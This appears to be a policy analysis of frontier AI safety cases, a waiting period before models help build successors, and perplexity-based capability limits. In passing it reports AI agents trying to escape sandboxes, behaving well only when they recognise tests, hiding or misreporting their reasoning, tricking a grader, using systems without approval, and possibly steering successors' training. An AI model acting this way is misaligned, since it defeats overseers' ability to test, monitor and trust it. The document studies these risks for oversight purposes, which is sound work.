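In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz outlines operational steps for developers. Before a training run, staff should hold a pre-mortem, in which they imagine the run has gone wrong and explain why. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist should all approve the run. Developers should be able to pause it or return to an earlier version of the model. After an incident, they should look for the root cause, examine how they detected the problem and publish what they found.

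Mowshowitz thinks all this would be far better than current practice but still not enough for a sufficiently advanced system. He would give the board and members of the technical staff a veto as well, and would count even blocked attempts at misbehaviour as incidents. He is right about attempts, because when an agent tries to break out of a sandbox, alignment has failed even if the sandbox holds. A developer that records only successful escapes will miss that failure.

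### A short case for internal deployment

Suppose a developer wants its staff to use a new coding agent for three months and expects them to give it 100,000 tasks. The developer defines a serious incident as an unauthorised action that harms someone outside the company or disables a safeguard.

The claim is that the expected number of serious incidents is at most 0.01, which puts the chance of one at no more than about 1 in 100. The argument is that an incident can occur only if the agent attempts a harmful action, software fails to block it, and the monitors and staff fail to stop it in time.

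The developer has run 30,000 realistic test tasks, and the agent made no serious attempt in any of them. At 95 per cent confidence, the true rate is therefore no higher than about 1 in 10,000, or ten attempts in 100,000 tasks. The developer has also staged many attempts itself. The software failed to block 1 per cent of them, and the monitors failed to stop 5 per cent in time. If both rates hold in real use, the expected number of serious incidents is at most 10 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.005, which is well within the limit.

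Two of the calculation's assumptions are especially doubtful. One is that the agent behaves the same way in tests and in real work. The other is that attempts that get past the software are no harder for the monitors to catch than other attempts. The table shows how the upper estimate changes if either assumption is false.

| Situation | Expected serious incidents in three months, at most |
|---|---|
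| Both assumptions are true | 0.005 |
| The agent recognises nine tests in ten, and never misbehaves when it does | 0.05 |
| The monitors miss everything that gets past the software | 0.1 |
| Both of these problems occur | 1 |

In the second row, only 3,000 of the 30,000 tests provide evidence about real behaviour, so the agent could make ten times as many attempts. In the third, the monitors add no protection. The test results are the same in every row, but the estimate varies by a factor of 200 because the assumptions differ. This dependence on assumptions is the main weakness of the case, and a reviewer who checked only the test results would miss it.

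The developer could respond by testing the monitors on attempts that had already got past the software. It could also make a smaller claim by allowing only 1,000 tasks at first. The expected number of serious incidents would then be at most 0.01 even with both problems, and the developer could allow more tasks once it had evidence from real work. OpenAI similarly restored only limited access to its long-running model in July after unexpected failures.

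A case like this should also include the conditions under which it stops being valid. A new version of the agent, access to new tools or a single serious attempt would each be reason enough to stop and write a new case.

### Lessons from other industries

Feakins and colleagues, who work on the safety of engineered systems, think that AI developers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the method. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and revise it until the system is taken out of service. Their argument that an aircraft engine is safe rests on careful choices made throughout its design, with testing as only one part. Much of the AI work they reviewed instead focuses on deployment, when the developer argues that a finished model is safe because tests have found nothing seriously wrong.

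This criticism applies well to GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's tests detected the problem in time to prevent a public release, but the company then had to investigate what in the model's training had caused it. In a case begun before training, OpenAI might have stated how it expected to reduce the model's laziness without weakening its respect for scope, and which result would require staff to stop.

OpenAI's September guidelines partly address the criticism because they apply during training, but they cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. Feakins and colleagues object to dividing a safety case by stage in this way because decisions at one stage affect the others. For example, choices about reinforcement learning can determine how well monitors work once staff are using the model. By 18 November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced, and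 it reviewed the combined protections at each stage.

The comparison with other industries has limits. An engine's designers know what each part is for and can often calculate when it will fail. Much of an AI model's behaviour comes from training, so its developers can't inspect a design to see why it acts as it does. A method that works for engines may therefore give less assurance for AI, even if developers follow it. Feakins and colleagues think the method would make developers identify hazards earlier, but they do not claim that it removes this uncertainty.

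They also warn of "paper safety", when writing the case becomes a bureaucratic exercise to justify a decision already made. This is a familiar problem in other industries. Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, has argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases, which he thinks make people reason worse. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Both may be right, since Greenblatt's complaint applies to a safety case that staff write at the end, while Feakins and colleagues describe one that staff use from the start.

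AI tools make it easier for developers to demonstrate safety only on paper. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) notes that a good safety case used to be sufficient evidence that its authors understood the system. A company in a hurry can now have an AI model write a coherent document that nobody at the company fully understands.

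They propose examining the people who make the decision. Each would write a short statement claiming to understand the case well enough to decide, and would have to show that they can explain it, reason about it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it and revise it. The statement would also list what the person does not understand and say whether that matters. In the coding agent example, an examiner could ask an executive how the estimate would change if the agent recognised most of its tests.

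Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two scenarios, including one in which a fictional robotics company wanted to use an AI coding agent. They found that the method could be applied and led to changes in the system and its safety case. However, they have not yet tried out the tests they devised for decision-makers, so it is unclear whether those tests can distinguish real understanding from good preparation. Developers that release a new model every few months may also not want to spend the time the method would require.

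### Doubts inside the companies

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reports that many employees no longer believe their companies' most powerful internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills that some models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced had shown signs of hiding their reasoning or giving misleading accounts of it.

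Some sources thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that the companies would put profit first.

All the sources are unnamed, so readers can't tell how many work at each company, how close they are to the models or whether they have reasons to exaggerate. Two dozen people would also be a small part of either workforce. Business Standard repeated the claims but relied on Axios. The account fits what OpenAI has said publicly about GPT-6.1 Astra and about the weaker monitorability of GPT-6 Astra, but there is no comparable public evidence for the stronger claim that some models may be impossible to control.

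OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that its responsibility began in training. It added that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow more security work.

Anthropic's point is strong. Keeping a model inside the company prevents customers from misusing it, but doesn't stop the model from exceeding its authority, and staff may give it access to more sensitive systems than any customer could. Fewer outsiders would be able to notice a problem. According to Rai, Jain said that OpenAI has a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. If developers keep their strongest models to themselves, the bar for internal use, which the public knows less about, will matter more.

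### Who has to be persuaded

A developer that writes its own safety case chooses the claim, the tests and the acceptable level of risk. It also loses money if it concludes that the model is not safe to release. Critics can reasonably say that such a case will persuade only the developer, particularly when nobody else can read it.

OpenAI's process did stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but this was not a very hard test of the company's willingness to lose money. OpenAI already had a leading model on the market and hoped to use the same base model for later versions. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. An agent that oversteps and misreports its work is a poor product as well as a dangerous one. It would be more impressive if OpenAI held back a model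 that customers liked and that failed only on a hidden risk.

A written case gives other people something specific to attack. In the coding-agent example, if a critic shows that the agent recognises most of its tests, the claim no longer follows from the evidence, even if the critic hasn't proved that the agent is dangerous. This works only if the critic can see the assumptions and has enough access to check them.

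OpenAI's new outside assessors will have some of that access. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, whether strong tests can provoke such subversion, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. According to ITPro, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations. These are the questions a developer is least able to judge for itself. But the access is limited. In an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, the researcher Sydney Von Arx complains that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees.

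An assessor can criticise a developer's safety case but can't reject it. In the nuclear industry, the operator writes the safety case because it knows the plant best, but a regulator can refuse permission to operate. AI developers should also write their own cases, because nobody else has the knowledge, but someone who doesn't profit from the release should have the power to reject them. Until someone has that power, developers could at least publish the claim, the pass marks and the main assumptions before they have the results, while keeping most of the evidence confidential. OpenAI could begin by naming the two evaluations on which GPT-6.1 Astra did worse and publishing its scores and the threshold it missed.

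## Models that help build their successors: the proposed waiting period

AI developers use their current models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. In June 2026, *When AI builds itself* reported that Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that for 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to make future models more capable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a legal minimum wait of 60 to 90 days in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

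### Limited and full self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to design and build more capable successors. In its limited form, people still direct the work. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei's account of the range of such uses. It runs from routine jobs that AI companies have given to models for years, such as writing code to filter data, to full recursive self-improvement, in which each model would build the next without any human involvement or understanding. Amodei thinks AI cannot yet do the latter but may be able to soon.

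Some people use the term only for the full form. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses it much more broadly, to include cases where people still do almost all the work. The broad definition is more useful for setting duties, because under the narrow one a developer would have none until people had left the process.

### Less time for every other duty

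If models improve faster, developers have less time to test each one, correct its faults and build safeguards. The next model may arrive before anyone has properly tested the previous one.

Faster progress also calls for a wider safety margin. If the threshold is 40 hours, tests are six months apart and the length of tasks that models can manage doubles every four months, a developer has to act when models reach about 14 hours. If AI then makes progress twice as fast, task length grows eightfold between tests, and the developer has to act at 5 hours.

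Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) describes other safeguards that could fail. Outside overseers may be unable to review decisions quickly enough, dangers that nobody thought to test for may go unnoticed, and whistleblowers may not have time to speak up. Forethought also worries that a misaligned model could subtly alter the training of its successors so that they share its aims. If a developer found a serious fault in a model that had already helped build three others, it would have to examine all four.

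Claude Mythos was a large jump in hacking ability. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, cannot rule out that automated research would bring jumps of that size every week or even every day. They also expect the gap between the models companies use internally and those the public can use to widen, which could give one company a lot of power.

### How much of the work AI does

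Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure is too high if those models overrate Claude's contribution. The share could also rise without people handing over any of their work. If staff did 100 tasks and Claude added 35 small ones that nobody would otherwise have attempted, Claude's share would be 26 per cent (35/135), assuming every task counted equally.

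In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI measured this itself, and people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

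METR's time horizons are an independent measure, similar to AISI's for cyber tasks but usually given for a 50 per cent success rate. The original study combined three sets of tasks, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. The easiest were single steps that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds, and the hardest included research problems that experts worked on for eight hours.

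A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required, and a model that fails half the time still needs someone to check its work. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes for a 50 per cent success rate, but 27 minutes for 80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

The measure no longer works well for the strongest models, because METR has too few tasks long enough to challenge them. If a model passes nearly all the tasks, testers can tell that its horizon is long but not how long. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview has a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and warned in May 2026 that any estimate above 16 hours is unreliable with its current tasks. The measure therefore cannot show whether progress has sped up since then, which is what a developer would most need to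 know.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from METR's study of Anthropic's internal data, published on 5 November. METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed staff and saw data on training, computing power and models that Anthropic had not released.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR's overall estimate is less certain, ranging from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

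In September, Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration. METR's estimate is newer, and its range includes speeds below twofold, so the two findings do not clearly contradict each other. METR also included unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that these raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure Anthropic had published with Claude Haiku 5.5. He writes that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. Fist and Khan report that a public index from the research organisation Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August. Outsiders may therefore not be able to see an acceleration until months after it starts.

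METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but cautioned that this figure was also uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. People mostly used the models as assistants. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's view that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

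METR's estimate may be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and models may have improved less on other work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster by comparison.

Anthropic's staff gave a far higher estimate. In informal polls, those with the best internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do.

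The growth in code has the same weakness. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, an eightfold increase implies Anthropic's researchers became more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagree. Even if he is right, a researcher who writes code twice as fast may have to wait for computing power to run an experiment.

The public cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends the removals in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a good reason not to publish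 them, but a government agency could read them in confidence.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

After reading the study, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. If she is right, Anthropic has met the first condition of its only firm promise to delay, but the conditions about its lead and its competitors still apply.

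McCandlish promised in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including how it measured up to the policy. METR has criticized such an analysis before. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) judged that the company had not adequately supported its case on automated research, because the case relied on a weak staff survey and overlooked the danger from faster progress before research was fully automated.

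In 2025, Forethought proposed that developers pause once AI had plausibly doubled the pace of software progress, unless they had strong protections in place. It considered AI that tripled the pace very dangerous. METR's estimate of 1.9 is close to the doubling threshold. However, Forethought measured progress against 2020–23 and in most cases required the faster pace to last 18 months, so METR's result does not show that a developer would have had to pause under Forethought's rule.

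### Could the process sustain itself?

A better model speeds up research, but the next improvement may also be harder to find, so research does not necessarily keep getting faster.

Suppose one generation takes 12 months to build and each new model doubles the speed of research. If each generation requires 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the next three take 9 months, about 7 months and about 5 months. If each requires three times as much, the next two take 18 and 27 months, so progress slows even though the models keep getting better at research.

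*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues that each improvement will probably take more effort than the last, so progress may level off. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a 60 per cent chance that progress would accelerate once AI had automated AI research, but its model involves a lot of guesswork. Fist and Khan add that developers could run short of computing power or data, or find that progress on problems with checkable answers does not carry over to messier work.

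METR saw no evidence of major obstacles that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the obstacles changed several times during the study. Current evidence does not show which pattern will hold, so a useful safeguard has to work in either case.

### How the waiting period would work

Anthropic's trial applies to each model that advances the frontier. During the 14-day wait, the company can still use the model for safety and security research once it has found the model safe for internal use, according to Mynavi News. Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

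The legal version is one of Amodei's five principles for legislation. For an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, it would bar developers from using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could then extend the period substantially. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps the chain reaction under control. The wait would also give people time to study a model before it helped to build another.

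The waiting period's effect depends on how long a successor takes to build. If each model builds only the next one and must wait before starting, the number of generations per year is 365 divided by the sum of the wait and the building time, both in days.

| Time to build a successor | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 generations a year | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
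| 30 days | 12 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 day | 365 | 24 | 6 | 4 |

The wait makes little difference when models take months to build, but it becomes a strong limit if AI can build them in days. With a 90-day wait, there could be at most about four generations a year, however fast the models worked. The main attraction of the idea is that nobody has to predict whether progress will accelerate.

The length of the waiting period also determines what testers can do before the model starts work on its successor. Two weeks is enough for automated tests and some simulated attacks. METR's study of Anthropic lasted 78 days, so a similar study would fit into 90 days but not 60. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues took nearly eight months from its start to publication, so even the longest wait in Amodei's initial range would be too short for a similar trial.

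Häggström thinks the 14-day trial is hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that AI escapes human control after six more generations and that nothing improves during each wait. Anthropic would then gain only 84 days (6 × 14). On the same assumptions, Amodei's legal minimum would add 360 to 540 days. Häggström would prefer that Anthropic stop trying to build such systems.

### Older models keep working

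All these calculations assume that research stops during the wait. In practice, a developer can keep using its older models, because the rule restricts only the new one.

If a developer takes 30 days to build each model and has to wait 60 days before using it to help build others, it could still finish a new model every 30 days, or 12 a year. But each would be built with the model three generations before it, instead of the one immediately before it. The wait would slow only how quickly improvements in one model helped produce later ones.

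This means the trial would slow Anthropic's research only slightly. The company finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Suppose a new model arrives every 45 days and doubles the speed of research, while the previous model multiplies it by 1.8. Using the previous model for the first 14 days would reduce total research by about 3 per cent. With a 60-day wait, each model's successor would arrive before the model could be used for this work, and the loss would be at least 10 per cent.

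Judging by these invented figures, a wait would only slightly slow progress of today's kind. It would slow progress more if each model were much better at research than the last, which is also when the danger would be greatest. Amodei can reasonably reply that the wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and that his other proposals deal with the general pace. A rule meant to slow research further would also have to limit what older models could do.

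### What counts as a new model

A developer can also make large gains without training an obviously new model, for example by writing better instructions, adding tools or continuing reinforcement learning. If the rule applied only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, a company could release a series of small updates that each fell below the limit. If the limit were a 10 per cent improvement on some index, five updates of 9 per cent would together raise the score by 54 per cent (1.09⁵ = 1.54) without triggering a wait.

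The solution is to compare each version with the last one that completed a wait, not with the version just before it. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons uses a fixed baseline for a similar reason. The rule should also cover copies saved during training, or a developer could put a nearly finished model to work before the waiting period began.

Someone still has to choose the index. Benchmark scores are simple to compare, but tests can become too easy for the best models, as METR's difficulties show. A cautious rule would start a waiting period whenever testers could no longer tell how much a model had improved.

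### What counts as safety work

Allowing safety work during the wait makes sense because a strong model can help find security flaws and faults in other models. But safety work can also make a model more capable. For instance, removing the loopholes that let a model cheat in training makes it more honest and probably also better at the tasks. Forethought warns that alignment work may be hard to separate cleanly from other work.

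A company under pressure would be tempted to call doubtful projects safety research. Banning all safety work would prevent this but waste much of the time the wait was meant to provide. A better rule would allow a short list of activities, such as testing models and repairing security flaws, and require approval for anything that changes how a future frontier model is trained. Assessors inside the company could check a sample of the model's tasks against the list.

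Developers should enforce the limit through access controls as well as instructions to staff, because a model might do forbidden research without any employee asking it to. In July, OpenAI's agents used shared systems in ways nobody had approved.

### If rivals do not wait

Amodei does not want Anthropic to adopt the longer period alone. In a passage quoted by Axios in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, he writes that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company with a 90-day lead lost 60 days in every generation, a rival that did not wait would overtake it during the second generation. If it lost 14 days each time, it would keep its lead until the seventh.

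Anthropic has reason to worry about this. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Forethought's proposal would let a developer exceed its own speed limit if it would otherwise fall behind a clearly less cautious competitor.

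Häggström rejects this kind of exception. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever its competitors do. Amodei disagrees that catastrophe is likely. He believes companies can build AI safely, and considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might develop the technology first.

Competition is a stronger argument against stopping than against a longer wait. A company that waits can continue its research with older models, so it would lose much less than 60 days in each generation. Anthropic could probably accept a wait of more than 14 days now, and could publish the results to show other companies how much time it had lost. A law would still be better, because a company that waited alone would lose more as models became more useful for research.

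A US law would not bind Chinese developers directly. Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them. That lead leaves time for several waiting periods but not an unlimited number, so a permanent speed limit would eventually need an agreement with China or another way to keep the lead.

### Who controls the clock

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that the regulator would be a single point of failure. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could stop it. He also expects large AI companies to write rules that keep smaller competitors out.

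The proposal would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would not have to wait. Companies trying to catch up with the leaders would have to, and they could afford fewer lawyers than the established companies to argue about the details. The power to extend the wait is the part of the proposal most open to abuse, because an agency that could renew it without limit could ban a model without saying so. The law could require published reasons for each extension, a fixed end date and a right of appeal.

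A weak regulator would also be a problem. In his review of Amodei's essay, Mowshowitz fears that companies could satisfy rules on risk reports and testing without respecting their purpose. A waiting period is easier to check, because inspectors can compare the date a model finished training with the record of its use. It is harder to judge whether the model is capable enough for the rule to apply, and companies should not be able to decide that alone.

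Fist and Khan suggest identifying the kinds of automated research most likely to cause severe harm, then encouraging companies to move staff and computing power from that work to safety research and practical uses of AI. This more targeted approach could be less of a burden than a general wait, but it requires officials to know in advance which research is dangerous. A fixed wait is cruder but requires less knowledge, so it is a better starting point while companies hold most of the evidence.

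## OpenAI's proposal for common capability limits based on perplexity

OpenAI has proposed limiting how capable new models can be, whereas Amodei's waiting period would restrict only what developers do with them. The proposal began with *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published on 22 November 2026. He wants developers to agree on limits that none of them will cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. He would base the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and on other measurements.

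Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, put the idea more broadly in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue for limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, exceeds human ability, because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if people could not understand it. They also propose that developers should pass each capability threshold only after showing that they have sufficient safeguards. The condition for the first threshold would focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have improved.

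The proposal is an if-then commitment for the whole industry. Existing frameworks mostly set thresholds for specific dangers, such as help with a cyber attack. A perplexity limit would instead be triggered by a model's general strength, even if nobody had yet found anything dangerous about the model.

### What perplexity measures

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The loss at that position is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 when p is 1, and it rises as p falls.

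Cross-entropy loss is the average of these losses over a text, and perplexity is the exponential of that average. For a text of T tokens:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/T) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ]

Here xₜ is the token at position t, p is the probability the model assigns to that token given all the earlier tokens, and Σ sums over all T positions.

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which average 0.77. The perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.15. On average, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

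Pachocki calls such a model a compressor. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that a token to which the model gave probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so a better predictor can store the same text in less space. OpenAI reports log-perplexity, which is the average loss. If it uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 would reduce storage from 1.43 to 1.10 bits per token, or by about 23 per cent.

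Better prediction can require more than knowledge of grammar. For example, a model can better predict the last line of a calculation if it can do the calculation.

### OpenAI's figures and the argument from them

OpenAI calculates its scores on a fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The scores and abilities in the table come from the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The perplexity column is again calculated assuming natural logarithms.

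| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Later models | Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model OpenAI used on open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking new results |
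| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

Pachocki's argument has five premises:

- Most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining. Prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mainly bring it out.
- Perplexity measures how successful pretraining has been.
- New abilities have appeared as perplexity fell, so more will probably appear as it falls further.
- Current ways of checking alignment will get worse as models improve, partly because the models will more often recognise tests.
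- AI could soon speed up pretraining research by more than it speeds up safety research.

He concludes that developers should agree on a first limit now, along with what they must achieve before passing it.

Pachocki uses mathematics as an example of how quickly things can change. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved problems for over a year. After it upgraded to a model at about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions arrived one after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks something similar could happen in deep learning research "as soon as 2027", because people have often overlooked simple ideas for years. OpenAI's loss already fell much faster in 2026. The company attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

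A limit based on perplexity is practical because a developer can measure perplexity during pretraining, long before it knows what the finished model can do. The measure also works the same way whether people or AI systems designed the model, which matters if AI takes over more of the research.

### Ability can rise while perplexity stays the same

The premise that pretraining provides most of a model's intelligence is the hardest to reconcile with the evidence. OpenAI measures perplexity on the base model, before reinforcement learning, so the score leaves out everything the model gains afterwards. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes Pachocki's admission that chain-of-thought reasoning brings "a drastic increase in capabilities" without reducing perplexity.

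Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this his main objection when he replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but argued that it has serious drawbacks as a limit. The figures below come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The last column shows scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Higher scores are better.

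| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. In the last months of that period, OpenAI's models became much better at capture-the-flag hacking exercises, and a developer watching only perplexity would have had no warning.

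Pachocki's best answer is that the base model still affects how much later training can achieve. OpenAI had worked on open mathematics problems for more than a year, but the groundbreaking results came only after the upgrade. This supports his claim, although the new model may have differed from the old one in other ways.

### How much would a limit slow progress?

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. It fitted a linear formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The formula predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its release date and its base model's perplexity.

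Scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same perplexity (95 per cent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. About 52 per cent of the progress (range 35 to 75 per cent) would therefore continue if perplexity stopped falling. At these rates, two years under a limit would bring 13.8 points of progress, about as much as one year without it.

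Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to closed models, or to a world in which reinforcement learning and extra computation during use are the only ways left to improve models. In that world, companies would put more staff and computing power into those methods, so progress would probably slow by less than half. Even so, a single rule that slowed AI progress by a third would have a large effect.

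The move to reinforcement learning could bring its own danger. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's concern that models trained more heavily this way may be more likely to become misaligned. Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments, among the thousands it uses for reinforcement learning, contributed to some recent incidents. OpenAI had a related problem in July, when its agents tried to trick the program that graded their work.

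Kaplan also reports that Anthropic's models with larger pretraining runs did better on an automated test of misalignment. The scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He cautions that this trend is hard to interpret because models have also become more aware of being tested.

But Kaplan concedes one of OpenAI's main points, that better pretraining can make a model harder to monitor. A stronger base model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. If developers limit only pretraining, their models may be easier to monitor but have learned worse behavior.

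### Do lower scores bring new abilities?

Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear between scores of 0.68 and 0.70, but he does not know what they will be and does not claim that anyone can predict from a score which will come next. He stresses that the past abilities were not obvious in advance, and says that developers may not be testing for the new ones.

This uncertainty is a good reason to have some general limit, because a developer that tests only for known dangers will miss a new one. But it also means there is little evidence for choosing any particular score. The step from 0.76 to 0.68 is the same size as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so another noticeable improvement would not be surprising, but a handful of earlier models is not enough to show whether it would be dangerous. OpenAI also matched the abilities to the scores after it already knew what the models could do.

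The shape of the curve may be misleading too. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that it is an artefact of how OpenAI took the measurements. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits that it has little held-out data. Ord also points out that recent models have had more training on code, which would help them on a test made of code. Ivanov's results offer some reassurance, because the main finding hardly changed when the study measured perplexity on web pages, code or other text. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor guide to the general ability of early models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

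Even if loss could be measured perfectly, its minimum would still be unknown. No model can reach a loss of 0, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Pachocki expects that as models approach the minimum, the loss will fall more slowly, but each small drop will represent a larger increase in intelligence.

If the floor is 0.50, a model with a loss of 0.76 has 0.26 of avoidable loss, and moving to 0.68 removes 31 per cent of it. If the floor is 0.65, the avoidable loss is only 0.11, and the same move removes 73 per cent. Evenly spaced limits could therefore allow bigger and bigger jumps in ability, and without knowing the floor, developers would not know how much closer together to put the limits.

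### Comparing scores from different developers

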